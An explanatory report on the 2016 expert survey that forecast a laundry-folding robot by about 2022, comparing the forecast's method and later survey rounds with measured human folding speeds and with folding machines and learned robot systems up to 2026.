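# The 2016 expert forecast that a robot would fold laundry as fast as a shop worker

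## What the survey asked and what the researchers answered

In the spring of 2016, a team from Oxford, Yale and AI Impacts, a research project that studies how AI may develop, asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do a range of human tasks. One was folding laundry as well and as fast as an ordinary clothing store worker. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this within 5.6 years, or by around the start of 2022. No robot was doing it by then. Most forecasts about AI concern large and distant events, but this one can be compared directly with what engineers built, because its date has passed and anyone can watch and time the chore.

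Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the survey's results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and the invitation did not mention its content, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. About four fifths of the respondents worked in academia. Grace and colleagues concede that a sample of machine learning specialists does not represent AI research as a whole, and they suggest that later surveys include roboticists. This limitation probably matters more for laundry than for most of the other questions, because a robot needs to handle cloth as well as run software.

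The survey was mainly about when machines would outperform people at everything. It also covered 32 narrow tasks, most of which needed only software, such as translation, video games and mathematics. Only three plainly required a robot: folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set, and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. Each respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, so each task received only a few dozen answers, including 30 for laundry.

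### The wording

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results, reproduces the questions. The laundry milestone is a single sentence: "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee." It sets a standard for quality and speed but does not limit the type of machine or its cost, so a purpose-built folding device would qualify as readily as a humanoid. By contrast, the LEGO item specified "non-specialized robotics hardware" and the race specified a two-legged body.

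Respondents had to say when the task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs in the field "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. They had to ignore whether any lab would choose to, so a task can be feasible even if nobody has done it or is trying to. If folding became feasible in February 2022, the machine might not exist until early 2023, even if a well-resourced lab started work immediately.

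### Thirty answers

Fourteen of the 30 respondents were asked how many years it would take until the chance of feasibility reached 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities question). The other sixteen were asked for the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years question). Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, who ran a follow-up survey in 2019, re-analysed the 2016 data and report the spread of answers for each group in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

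| 2016 laundry question | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 100 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 2 | 5.2 | 10 | 15 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 27% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Chance within 20 years | 20% | 74% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Chance within 50 years | 70% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

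The medians match those that AI Impacts published, except that AI Impacts has 95% for the chance within 20 years.

Answers to the two versions of the question can be compared at mid-2026, ten years after the survey. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median date for a 90% chance was mid-2026. In the fixed-years group, the median chance by that date was 55%. Groups of fourteen and sixteen could differ this much by luck, but in most of the survey, people who had to name a probability for a given year gave later forecasts than people who had to name a year for a given probability. Logically, both versions ask for points on the same curve. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which version yields more accurate predictions, so they averaged the two with equal weight.

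The disagreement between individuals was larger still. One person thought even odds were a year away, and another thought they were a century away.

Even so, only two of the 32 tasks had an earlier median date than laundry folding: beating the best players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds (3 years) and winning the World Series of Poker (3.6 years). The respondents expected a folding robot before a machine that could translate like an untrained bilingual person (8 years) or write a good high-school history essay (9.6 years). The median was 8.4 years for the LEGO task and 11.8 years for the street race.

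### From thirty answers to one date

The published figure of 5.6 years is not the middle answer of the 30. Grace and colleagues built it in steps.

The researchers treated each person's three answers as points on a curve showing how the chance of feasibility grows with time. They fitted a gamma curve to those points, a standard curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey, rises, and levels off towards 100%. Two numbers determine the curve. The shape governs how the rise begins, and the scale stretches the curve along the time axis. The researchers chose both by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three points. They then combined all the respondents' curves by taking their mean height at each date. The median date is where the combined curve crosses 50%.

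An invented example with two respondents (an illustration, not survey data) shows the arithmetic. For a gamma curve with shape 4, the chance that the task is feasible by year *t* is

1 − e^(−z) × (1 + z + z²/2 + z³/6), where z is *t* divided by the scale.

If the first person's curve has a scale of 1.5 years, it gives about 5% at 2 years, 50% at 5.5 years and 90% at 10 years, close to the medians of the fixed-probabilities group. If the second person's curve has a scale of 2.5 years, it gives about 57% at 10 years and 96% at 20, close to the medians of the fixed-years group, and does not reach 50% until about 9.2 years. At 7 years, the first curve gives 68% and the second gives 31%. Their average is just under 50%, so the combined median is about 7 years.

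The real figure is lower than 7 because of individual answers that the medians do not show, though the quartiles hint at them. A quarter of the fixed-probabilities group put even odds at roughly three years or sooner, and a quarter of the fixed-years group put the ten-year chance at about 90% or higher. Answers like these produce curves that can climb steeply in the first few years and raise the average curve early. Very late answers affect the average curve less than one might expect. The person who put even odds a century away raises the mean answer to that question to 15.1 years, but in an average of 30 curves no single person can move the height at any date by more than a thirtieth.

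The forecast of 5.6 years gives a date between December 2021 and February 2022, depending on which day of the survey it is counted from. That date is the midpoint of a wide distribution. In the re-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the averaged curve reaches 25% in early 2018 and 75% in late 2030, so the respondents as a group left a one-in-four chance that folding would still not be feasible by then.

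The midpoint also depends on the method. Zhang and colleagues preferred to take the median of everyone's shape numbers and the median of their scale numbers, then draw one curve from those two values. They cite evidence that this gives more accurate forecasts, and it is less sensitive to outliers. In the two-person example, the midpoint changes only from about 7.0 years to 7.3. With the 30 real answers, the median date moves by two years, from early 2022 to early 2024. Neither date is a mistake, but the 30 answers are too scattered to show how many months the experts were off by.

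### The same item in 2019, 2022 and 2023

Zhang and colleagues asked a new group about the laundry milestone in 2019. They contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences, received 524 responses and used 296 of them for the forecasts. Most of the answers date from September and October 2019, but after a technical error, the team sent part of the sample a corrected questionnaire in March 2020. Thirty-six people answered the laundry item.

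Zhang and colleagues kept the description of the task but changed the test for reaching it. They asked when folding would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible. They wanted milestones that an outsider could check, and nobody can directly observe what a lab could do within a year if it tried. The new test is harder to pass because somebody has to want to build the machine and then show it. A later date in the 2019 survey therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become more pessimistic.

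The forecast date moved later in the 2019 survey. The new median fell in late 2025 by the averaging method used in 2016, and in early 2026 by the median-parameters method. The expected wait from the time of the survey was about six years, little changed from 5.6 years in 2016. A randomisation test by Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets of laundry forecasts (p = 0.81).

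The separate medians show how noisy the answers from such small groups are. Nineteen people saw the fixed-probabilities question, and their medians were 3, 10 and 15 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Seventeen saw a fixed-years question with shorter horizons, and their medians were 5% within one year, 50% within five and 80% within ten. The chance at ten years was therefore 50% by the first group's medians and 80% by the second's. In 2016, the fixed-years group was more cautious than the fixed-probabilities group.

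Zhang and colleagues also surveyed the original respondents again. Five people answered the laundry item in both years, and their averaged curves moved from late 2021 to late 2026. Three of the five had the fixed-probabilities version, and their median answer for even odds was five years in both surveys, which were more than three years apart. That is too few people to support a general claim, and the change of wording also affects their answers.

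*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on two larger surveys that reused the 2016 definition of "feasible". The first ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and had 738 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML. The second ran from 5 to 24 October 2023 and had 2,778 respondents, because the team had widened the pool to six publication venues. In 2023 each task received around 250 estimates, roughly eight times as many as laundry received in 2016, so chance should distort the result far less.

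Folding laundry was among the tasks that the 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years (by October 2033). For most tasks the expected date had moved closer since 2022, in a year that included the launch of ChatGPT, but the date for laundry barely moved. In the preprint of the same study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compared answers from people who saw the fixed-probabilities question in each year. After trimming extreme answers, they found that the average wait for a 50% chance of folding had shortened by 0.67 years. The confidence interval ran from 3.4 years longer to 4.7 years shorter, and the p-value was 0.71, so the data are compatible with no change.

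Any median date from these two rounds had to be later than the one from 2016. A gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so a forecast from June 2022 cannot have its midpoint in February 2022, even if many respondents believed that a good lab could already build the machine. The team kept every 2016 task on the list, including any that its members would have judged already achieved. For laundry, a later date alone is therefore weak evidence that respondents thought the milestone was still out of reach. The length of the wait they forecast is more informative.

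The 2023 round is the latest that these accounts describe. AI Impacts' own page on it, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), mentions no later round in its July 2025 revision, and neither does the journal article that followed in October.

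## What the standard demands, and the machines built before 2022

The one-sentence milestone does not specify which garments count, how they are positioned at the start, or how quickly and neatly a typical shop worker folds them. Whether a given machine passes depends heavily on these details.

### Garments and starting position

"Laundry" suggests a mixed load, and "clothing store employee" points to clothes rather than towels and sheets, so a fair reading covers at least shirts, T-shirts, trousers and sweaters in various sizes. Robotics researchers work with similar sets. *Flat'n'Fold* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of recorded folding demonstrations, uses 44 items drawn from those four kinds of clothing plus towels and napkins. Socks are a borderline case because every household washes them but shops mostly sell them in packs.

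The starting position matters more. A shop worker often refolds a sweater that a customer has left half open on a table, whereas laundry comes out of a dryer in a heap. If the garment could start flat, the question would have been nearly trivial in 2016. Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, a doctoral student who helped lead a towel-folding project at Berkeley, said in *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* (Ness, 2010) that standard manufacturing techniques could already fold cloth from a known position, and that the bottleneck was getting it into that position from a pile. A median forecast of 5.6 years therefore makes most sense for a machine that starts from a heap.

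### Seconds per item

The survey gave no folding time for humans, and no study seems to have timed a representative group of shop workers. The available figures range from about 9 to 35 seconds per item.

The fastest standard comes from the clothing chain Uniqlo. Washingtonian (2016) reported it as a stack of seven items in a minute, or 8.6 seconds each. The factory helps staff by steaming creases into the garments where the folds should go, and employees learn to fold clothes against their own bodies instead of on a table. The chain also holds contests for speed and quality. Its target is probably faster than the median across all clothing shops.

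*Video Dataset of Human Demonstrations of Folding Clothing For Robotic Folding*, by Verleysen, Biondina and wyffels, provides the best measurement of how fast ordinary people fold. They put a table with three cameras in a Belgian public library and at a second public site, and recorded visitors and students folding 1,000 items from a basket. The recordings contain 304,820 frames at 10 frames per second, or about 30 seconds per item from heap to stack. Shirts made up 88% of the items, towels 9% and hoodies 3%. The participants were sitting down, and their instructions did not mention speed, so someone who folds for a living should be faster.

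The American Laundry News column *Automatic Folder an Impactful Machine* implies a similar figure for towels and blankets, about 35 seconds per piece by hand. According to the column, a folding machine with one operator handles up to 800 pieces an hour, or one every 4.5 seconds, and needs 87% less labour than hand folding. The column recommends buying such machines, so it may overstate how slow hand folding is.

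Folding speed also depends heavily on experience. A laundry owner writing in PlanetLaundry, another trade publication, suggests that a new employee might need 35 minutes to fold a dryer load of towels that an experienced one could finish in about 10.

The median shop worker probably falls somewhere between Uniqlo's 9 seconds and the library visitors' 30. This range is too wide to judge a machine that is nearly as fast as a worker, but a machine that takes more than 35 seconds per item is too slow by any of these figures. The comparison should use throughput, meaning correctly folded items per hour, including time spent on failures and retries. At 30 seconds per item, a person folds 120 items an hour, and at Uniqlo's pace, 420.

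### What counts as folding "as well"

Researchers have no single measure of a good fold. In *SpeedFolding* (2022), Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues asked three reviewers to judge each result and took the majority vote. *Learning to Fold Real Garments with One Arm* (2022) combines a check for wrinkles with a measure of how much the folded shirt's outline overlaps a target outline. *RoboFolDeX* (2026), a benchmark for folding robots, scores neatness from 0 to 5 based on shape, compactness, flatness, stability and the alignment of edges. A score of 5 is close to careful human folding.

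A shop display probably needs a fold near the top of that scale. A pass-or-fail vote is more lenient, since a lumpy but recognisable fold might pass. Reliability matters too, because people very rarely fail to fold a T-shirt.

### Why cloth is hard for a robot

A mug keeps its shape when a robot picks it up, so software can store one model of the mug and search the camera image for it. A T-shirt changes shape whenever something touches it and can lie in a practically unlimited number of ways. Computer vision in 2010 was based largely on work on rigid objects, and Ness reports that it could not handle this variety.

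The folds in crumpled cloth also often hide the corners, hems and sleeves that a robot needs to find. In the experiments with a one-armed robot, a T-shirt dropped six times covered on average only 37.5% of the area it would cover when flat. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) adds that a shirt may be inside out, with one sleeve trapped under another garment.

Then the robot has to grip a thin sheet lying on a hard surface. A two-fingered gripper can easily close on nothing, or pinch the front and back of a shirt together when it needs only one layer. Avigal and colleagues put a thin sponge mattress on the table so the fingers could reach under the fabric, and added small 3D-printed teeth to the fingertips. The gripper tilts 8 degrees to put one fingertip lower than the other, then slides a centimetre sideways to scoop up the cloth. With these adjustments, more than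 96% of grasps on familiar garments held. Most of the failures happened when the robot stretched the cloth before flinging it open.

Some of these difficulties remain even when a person controls the robot. When Zhuang and colleagues had a person control a two-armed robot through a virtual-reality headset, the operator struggled to see the edges of the garment and eventually moved the robot's arms by hand.

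Verleysen and colleagues divide the job into five steps:

- **Grasping:** pick one item out of the heap.
- **Unfolding:** find points to hold, such as two corners or shoulders, and open the item out.
- **Flattening:** remove the wrinkles. A shirt can be spread over nearly its full area and still be too creased to fold well, so Avigal and colleagues trained their system to recognise when a garment was smooth enough.
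- **Folding:** turn one part over another along a series of lines. This is the easy part for a machine once the garment lies flat in a known position.
- **Stacking:** move the item to the pile without undoing the folds.

Robots spent most of their time on the steps before folding. *A Data-Centric Approach For Dual-Arm Robotic Garment Flattening* (2022) reports that Baxter, a two-armed research robot, took on average 29 seconds to recognise the garment's shape, 79.8 seconds for the first grasp, 60.2 seconds for the second and 52.6 seconds to stretch the garment flat. That adds up to about 222 seconds before the first fold. In a sample recording from the Belgian library project, a person picked a hoodie out of the heap and unfolded it in about 11 seconds.

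### How the machines measured up

The table compares the main types of folding machine that existed by about 2022, including SpeedFolding, which appeared some months after the median date.

| Machine | Seconds per item | Who gets the item from heap to flat? | What it folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial towel folders | 3 to 4.5 | A person | Towels and other flat linen |
| Berkeley's PR2 (2010) | About 1,200, later 90 | The robot | Towels |
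| Laundroid (2018 prototype) | Up to 600 | The robot | Household clothes |
| FoldiMate (2019 prototype) | 5 to 15, after loading | A person | Shirts, trousers, medium towels |
| SpeedFolding (August 2022) | 88 to 176 for T-shirts, 68 for a towel | The robot | T-shirts and a towel |

Laundries that serve hotels and hospitals have long had industrial machines that fold far faster than people. Girbau's *FT Towel Folding Machine*, a manufacturer's product page, advertises up to 1,200 towels an hour, or 3 seconds each, using mechanical blades or jets of air. Thomasnet's *Continental Girbau Debuts Folding & Stacking Equipment* describes a smaller model that folds up to 1,000 items an hour (3.6 seconds each), but operators place every item on the feeding table by hand. These machines easily meet the standard for speed, and their folds are consistent. But a person has to grasp, unfold and flatten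 each item first, and the machines handle rectangular cloth, not clothes with sleeves.

Automating the manual part was still experimental in 2022. *A 300 tonne challenge for the AI industry*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a prototype that picked up a towel and flattened it for folding, but ran below working speed.

*Cloth grasp point detection based on multiple-view geometric cues* (Maitin-Shepard et al., 2010) describes a robot that folded towels taken from a heap. The robot was a prototype of the PR2, a general-purpose machine with two arms and no special tools for cloth. It picked up a towel, turned it in front of two cameras until it had located two adjacent corners, then folded it on a table, smoothing it after each fold. It succeeded in all 50 trials, using towels of various sizes, colours and materials that it had not encountered before.

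The robot took 20 minutes per towel, according to Michigan Public (2015). Pieter Abbeel, who led the work with Maitin-Shepard, said in the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011) that matching all the pixels between two images took two or three seconds. The robot needed so many viewpoints that finding one corner could take five minutes. It then had to find the other corner the same way, so the search alone could take half of the 20 minutes.

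Abbeel's group later found a simpler method. The software started with a list of every garment the robot might be holding and every point where it might be gripping it. It ruled out possibilities by checking the lowest point of the cloth when it hung from one gripper and its outline when it hung from both. By 2015, the robot could fold a towel in a minute and a half, more than thirteen times as fast as about five years earlier. This may help to explain why researchers in 2016 were optimistic. But 90 seconds is three times as long as a library visitor took with mostly shirts, and the robot could still fail on a bundled-up sock. The PR2 was reliable enough with towels to meet the standard, but it was too slow and did not meet the standard with clothes.

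In 2015, the Japanese company Seven Dreamers unveiled a prototype of **Laundroid**, a cabinet-sized machine meant to fold a whole load of clothes without help. According to Ubergizmo's *Company that made $16,000 laundry folding robot goes bankrupt* (2019), cameras and robotic arms scanned the load, and a server connected by Wi-Fi analysed the images to work out how to fold each item. The machine could then sort the clothes by type or by family member.

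Laundroid took up to 10 minutes per shirt, according to Geekspin's *Japanese folding laundry machine maker has gone bankrupt* (2019). At that speed, it could be about 20 times slower than the library visitors. The quality of its folding is hard to assess because the company, citing confidentiality, blurred the footage of the arms at work (The Verge, 2018). The machine was also unreliable. A Verge reporter later recalled that it broke at the 2018 Consumer Electronics Show (CES) in Las Vegas because its software could not handle a black T-shirt.

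Seven Dreamers had substantial funding, more than ¥10 billion according to The Japan Times (2019), and planned to sell its Laundroid for about $16,000. The company had wanted one machine to wash, dry, iron and fold, with a simpler version that only folded and sorted, according to Engadget (2019). It filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, owing about ¥2.25 billion ($20.1 million) to 200 creditors, and never sold a Laundroid. The Laundroid attempted more of the milestone than the other machines did, including starting from a heap and handling a variety of clothes, but it was much too slow.

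**FoldiMate** avoided most of the problems that defeated Laundroid by leaving them to the user. The owner clipped each garment to the front, and the machine pulled it in, folded it and added it to a stack. At CES in January 2019, a reporter for The Verge (2019) clipped in a T-shirt and got it back neatly folded in about five seconds. Digital Trends' *Foldimate's laundry folding machine is cool, but is it necessary?* (2019) put the time at 10 to 15 seconds for a shirt or a pair of trousers, using clothes the company supplied. Five seconds is faster than Uniqlo's target, 10 to 15 seconds is within the human range, and both reporters were happy with the folds. Neither figure shows how long a person would take to untangle and clip a whole load, which is the part that counts towards the milestone.

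FoldiMate's machine could not take baby clothes or large bed linen, and its expected release date kept moving back. Reviewed's *Lazy people rejoice* gave a release date of 2018, and Which?'s *Would you pay £725 for a machine that folds your laundry?* gave the end of 2019. FoldiMate first brought a working prototype to CES in 2019, its third time at the show. By then, Good Morning America (2019) reported, the company had a target price of $980 but no launch date. The company never delivered the machine to customers.

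SpeedFolding, by Avigal and colleagues at Berkeley and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, was the strongest published result from around the median date. It used a neural network to control an ordinary two-armed industrial robot. The network used an overhead view of the crumpled garment to select an action and a position for each gripper. The robot could fling the garment to open it out, drag it to straighten a sleeve, or pick up one part and place it elsewhere. Once the network classified the garment as smooth enough, the robot folded it along lines the user had specified.

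To train the robot, people labelled 600 images in an hour, the robot practised 2,200 actions by itself in 16 hours, and people relabelled another 1,500 examples in three hours. All of the training used a single T-shirt.

On that T-shirt, the robot succeeded in 93% of trials and averaged 116.9 seconds per successful fold, including time spent on failures. A faster method combined a fling with the first fold and cut this to 87.9 seconds, or 40.9 folds an hour, but it required the shirt's dimensions in advance. With an unfamiliar T-shirt, success fell to 80% and the time rose to 176.3 seconds. A towel took 68.1 seconds with 87% success, after the researchers added 20 images of smooth towels to the training data.

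Each of these figures comes from only 15 trials, so 93% means one failure and 80% means three. Avigal and colleagues also left out trials that ended early because the software could not plan a movement, so the true throughput was somewhat lower.

SpeedFolding was much faster than earlier robots, which managed three to six folds an hour according to its paper. At its best, it was still about three times slower than the library visitors, and with a new T-shirt it was nearly six times slower. Michigan Public (2022) cites a dry-cleaning company's estimate that folding an average load takes about 20 minutes. In that time, the robot would fold 10 to 13 garments. It started from a crumpled garment, as the milestone requires, but it handled one item at a time instead of a mixed heap, and it was neither fast nor reliable enough.

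### The position at the start of 2022

The fast machines needed a person to open out the cloth, and the machines that opened it out themselves were too slow. *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (2023), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), describes a robot system built by the Munich start-up Sewts to load flat linen into a fast folder. The system uses a 3D camera to find seams and corners, and robot arms to feed the linen into an industrial folding machine. A Bavarian laundry has used it since November 2022, averaging 500 to 600 pieces an hour, or 6 to 7 seconds each, which the IFR describes as comparable to a human operator.

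That system started work about ten months after the median date, and it handled towels and similar linen, not clothes. At the start of 2022, no publicly known machine could take mixed clothing from a heap and fold it as well and as fast as a shop worker. This alone does not rule out that a leading lab could have built one within a year.

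## Robots that learned to fold, 2024 to 2026

SpeedFolding's software chose from a short list of actions. In the folding robots that attracted most attention from 2024 onwards, a single neural network instead turned camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. Engineers call this a vision-language-action model, and they train it mostly on recordings of people operating the robot's arms to do the job.

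### How π0 works

In October 2024, the robotics company Physical Intelligence released π0 (pronounced "pi zero"), an early example of a network that could control a robot to fold clothes from a bin. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) describe its two parts in *π0*. The larger is PaliGemma, an openly available vision-language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It had already learned from internet images and text, so π0 began with some general knowledge of what objects look like and what people call them. Black and colleagues added a smaller part, the "action expert", which has 300 million parameters and generates movements.

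Each time the network runs, it receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. It outputs the next 50 movement commands, which is one second of motion for a folding robot that takes 50 commands a second. The robot carries out the first half-second, and then the network runs again with new images. One run takes about 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, so the robot can adjust its movements soon after a sleeve slips out of its gripper.

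The action expert uses a technique called flow matching. In training, the engineers blend a recorded movement with random noise, and the network learns which direction leads from the noise towards the real movement. To generate a new movement, the network starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps:

new movement = current movement + 0.1 × predicted direction

Flow matching suits cloth because there are usually several good ways to pick up a crumpled shirt. A network that gave one average answer might aim between the two sleeves and grasp neither. With flow matching, different starting noise can lead to different complete movements, each of which makes sense.

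Black and colleagues trained the model in two stages. The first used about 10,000 hours of the company's robot data, covering 68 tasks on seven types of robot, along with public data from other laboratories. The second used carefully chosen demonstrations of a single job, from 5 hours for the simplest jobs to 100 or more for the most complex. These demonstrations showed a fluent, consistent method, but Black and colleagues found that a model trained only on them was brittle, since they contained few of the mistakes and recoveries that were common in the broader data.

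### The laundry test

For the laundry test, Black and colleagues put three shirts and two pairs of shorts of various sizes, randomly crumpled, into a bin. A stationary two-armed robot had to take out one item at a time, and it attempted each item twice. It earned one point for getting the item onto the table, one for flattening it, one for folding it and one for adding it to the stack. Each attempt could last about five minutes.

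The fully trained model averaged more than half of the available points. It is hard to tell from that score how much laundry was folded, because a robot that flattened every garment and folded none would score exactly half. Black and colleagues reported scores but not folding times, and acknowledged that some of their tasks did not work reliably. The time limit was ten times as long as the library visitors took per item.

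When a T-shirt started flat on the table, π0 folded it almost every time, even without the second stage of training. Taking a garment from the heap and spreading it flat was still the hard part, as it had been for the PR2.

### Learning from practice

Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) describes the limits of training robots to copy people. A small error puts the robot in a situation slightly different from any in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make a bigger error, so errors compound. A robot that only imitates is also unlikely to become much faster than the person who operated its arms during the recordings, and people fold slowly when operating a robot.

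The company's answer, in November 2025, was to let the robot practise. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in the paper *π∗0.6*, describe a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by using the results of its own attempts:

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, a human operator takes over to correct a serious mistake.
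2. A second network learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. Every moment that passes counts against an attempt, and failure carries a large penalty, so the scoring favours speed as well as success.
3. The software uses these estimates to label each action as better or worse than a set threshold. Human corrections always get the better label.
4. The engineers retrain the main model on all the attempts, good and bad, with the labels attached. At work, the robot receives the "better" label as part of its instructions, which steers it towards the more effective actions.

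Two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, without human corrections, raised throughput by 50%. More than 90% of attempts succeeded within the 200-second limit. Amin and colleagues also trained the robot on eleven kinds of laundry, including jeans, sweaters and socks, and tested it on one of the hardest, a button-up shirt, with a 500-second limit. Practice more than doubled throughput on the shirt and roughly halved the failures, but the success rate stayed below the 90% range of the other tasks.

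Physical Intelligence charted its robot's laundry throughput on a scale that ends at 70 successful folds an hour, so the robot averaged at least 51 seconds per item, compared with about 30 for the library visitors. It was probably slower outside the laboratory. In a home it had not seen before, the robot took over two hours to fold 50 unfamiliar items, or roughly two and a half minutes each.

An independent researcher soon combined a variant of the same training method with other techniques for the LeHome Challenge, a garment-folding contest at a major robotics conference. The system, described in *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026), came first of 62 teams in simulation and second in the final with real robots.

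Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), published in April, reports that the company's next model, a general one, matched the success rates of the specialised π∗0.6 models, including on laundry, and sometimes exceeded their throughput. The model could also fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had collected no folding data on that robot. The Decoder reports that it succeeded 80% of the time. Human operators with an average of 375 hours' experience of remote control did about equally well on their first attempts with those arms. This result shows how well the skill transfers between robots, but not how the robot's speed compares with that of a person folding by hand.

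### Towels and napkins

The published results closest to human speed come from robots that fold one simple kind of item. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, June 2025) reported that a two-armed system from the start-up Dyna Robotics had folded more than 850 cloth napkins in 24 hours. The robot took each napkin from a stack and folded it four times. It had a 99.4% success rate and worked at 60% of human speed.

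Dyna's robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, an average of about 100 seconds each. If that is 60% of human speed, a person would need about a minute per napkin. Either the robot was compared with a slow person, or the 60% described its pace while folding and left out pauses. Dyna has since put its robots into hotels and laundries, where they work up to 16 hours a day, according to heise online.

In November 2026, the French start-up Gobano Robotics reported that its robot had worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reports that the purpose-built robot picked white towels from a heap and folded them with 99.5% success, at 68% of a human worker's throughput. Gobano says the robot can detect and correct its own mistakes. Nikitas (2026), in *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*, reports that it worked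 without human help.

The robot folded at 68% of human throughput, so if the human worker took 35 seconds per towel, the hand-folding estimate from American Laundry News, the robot took about 51. Its time would be shorter if the worker was faster. In an 18-hour shift, the robot produces as much as a person would in about 12 hours, which could make it worth buying. But the laundry milestone requires a machine to fold as fast as a worker, so working longer hours does not meet it.

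The fastest way to fold towels is still to have a robot feed them into a conventional folding machine. FANUC, which supplies the robot arms for Sewts's loading system, says the system handles up to 700 towels an hour, or about 5 seconds each, which easily matches human speed.

### Clothes

Weave Robotics sells a home laundry robot called Isaac and also runs folding robots in laundromats. DeGeurin writes that home robots from Weave and LG cost several thousand dollars and describes them as products for early adopters. In Physical Intelligence's *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (2026), Weave's engineers describe robots at a San Francisco laundromat that used π0.6, the model on which π∗0.6 was based, to fold customers' T-shirts, long-sleeved tops, shorts, trousers and other clothes. When a robot had trouble, a remote specialist stepped in to produce a presentable fold.

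The system ran autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), leaving nearly five minutes of human control in every hour. A robot can work alone and still fold badly, so this figure isn't a success rate. Including Weave's own data in the model's early training halved the number of interventions per load. The engineers also say the robots became faster, but they give no time per garment.

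The most detailed results for clothes come from Sunday, a company developing a wheeled home robot called Memo. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview*, published on 17 July 2026, covers 785 attempts in rooms new to the robot. The garments came from nine categories, including T-shirts, blouses, trousers and leggings, in sizes from XXS to 8XL. They started crumpled in baskets or piles. The robot folded and stacked the clothes without human control in 778 attempts, a success rate of 99.1%.

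Sunday also tested how much general training data helps. The company gave several versions of its model the same final training on folding but varied the amount of earlier general data, recorded from people using its sensor equipment. With none of this earlier data, the robot succeeded in 96% of attempts in familiar conditions and 14% in unfamiliar ones. With all of it, both figures were 100%, in tests of 50 attempts each.

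The robot's speed was much less impressive. The median successful fold took 2 minutes 13 seconds, including retrieval of the garment and any retries. Shorts took 74 seconds and thin long-sleeved tops took 164. Only about a tenth of all folds took less than 82 seconds. At the mean time of 2 minutes 19 seconds, the robot would fold about 26 garments an hour, compared with 120 for the library visitors.

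Memo's median time for T-shirts, 135 seconds, falls within SpeedFolding's 2022 range of 88 to 176 seconds. The two tests differ, since Memo had to find garments in a pile and work on beds in unfamiliar rooms. But between the two tests, robots improved mainly in reliability and in the variety of clothes and surroundings they could handle, and much less in speed.

In the same post, Sunday announced that it would place Memo with families in autumn 2026 through a beta programme.

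| System | Items and starting state | Success | Speed | Human help | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (2024) | Shirts and shorts, crumpled in a bin | Over half of available points | Limit of about 300 seconds per item | None in the test | Physical Intelligence |
| Dyna (2025) | Napkins, in a stack | 99.4% | About 100 seconds each; reported as 60% of human speed | None in the 24-hour run | Dyna |
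| π∗0.6 (2025) | T-shirts and shorts, in a basket | Over 90% | At least 51 seconds per item | None in the test | Physical Intelligence |
| Weave with π0.6 (2026) | Customers' mixed clothes, by the load | No rate given; 92% of time autonomous | No time given | Remote specialists | Weave |
| Memo with ACT-2 (July 2026) | Nine types of clothing, in piles and baskets | 99.1% | Median of 133 seconds | None in counted successes | Sunday |
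| Gobano (November 2026) | White towels, in a heap | 99.5% | 68% of a worker's throughput | None reported | Gobano |

In every row, the robot's developer or operator measured its performance. The LeHome final was an outside test, but it ranked robots against each other, so a high place does not show how close a robot is to human performance.

### How to read a folding demonstration

Most people see these robots in short videos, which can make them look much better than the results in the table. Epoch AI, a research group that assesses AI capabilities, warns that a robot can appear to have mastered a task in a demonstration and still be unreliable in real use. In its 2026 assessment, most household tasks had not reached commercial deployment.

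Playback speed is the simplest problem. At five times normal speed, Memo's median fold would appear to take 27 seconds, about as long as a library visitor takes. Time-lapse is a reasonable way to show a shift lasting many hours, and Physical Intelligence offers real-time versions of its long π∗0.6 videos. But clips often circulate without a speed label, so viewers may need to check the movement of people or a clock in the background to judge the robot's pace.

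How a company selects which attempts to publish matters as much. Physical Intelligence notes that it is not hard to train a robot that succeeds half the time. Such a robot has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and the company can publish only that success. A long unedited run is much better evidence, because a robot that succeeds 90% of the time has only about a 0.5% chance of folding 50 items in a row.

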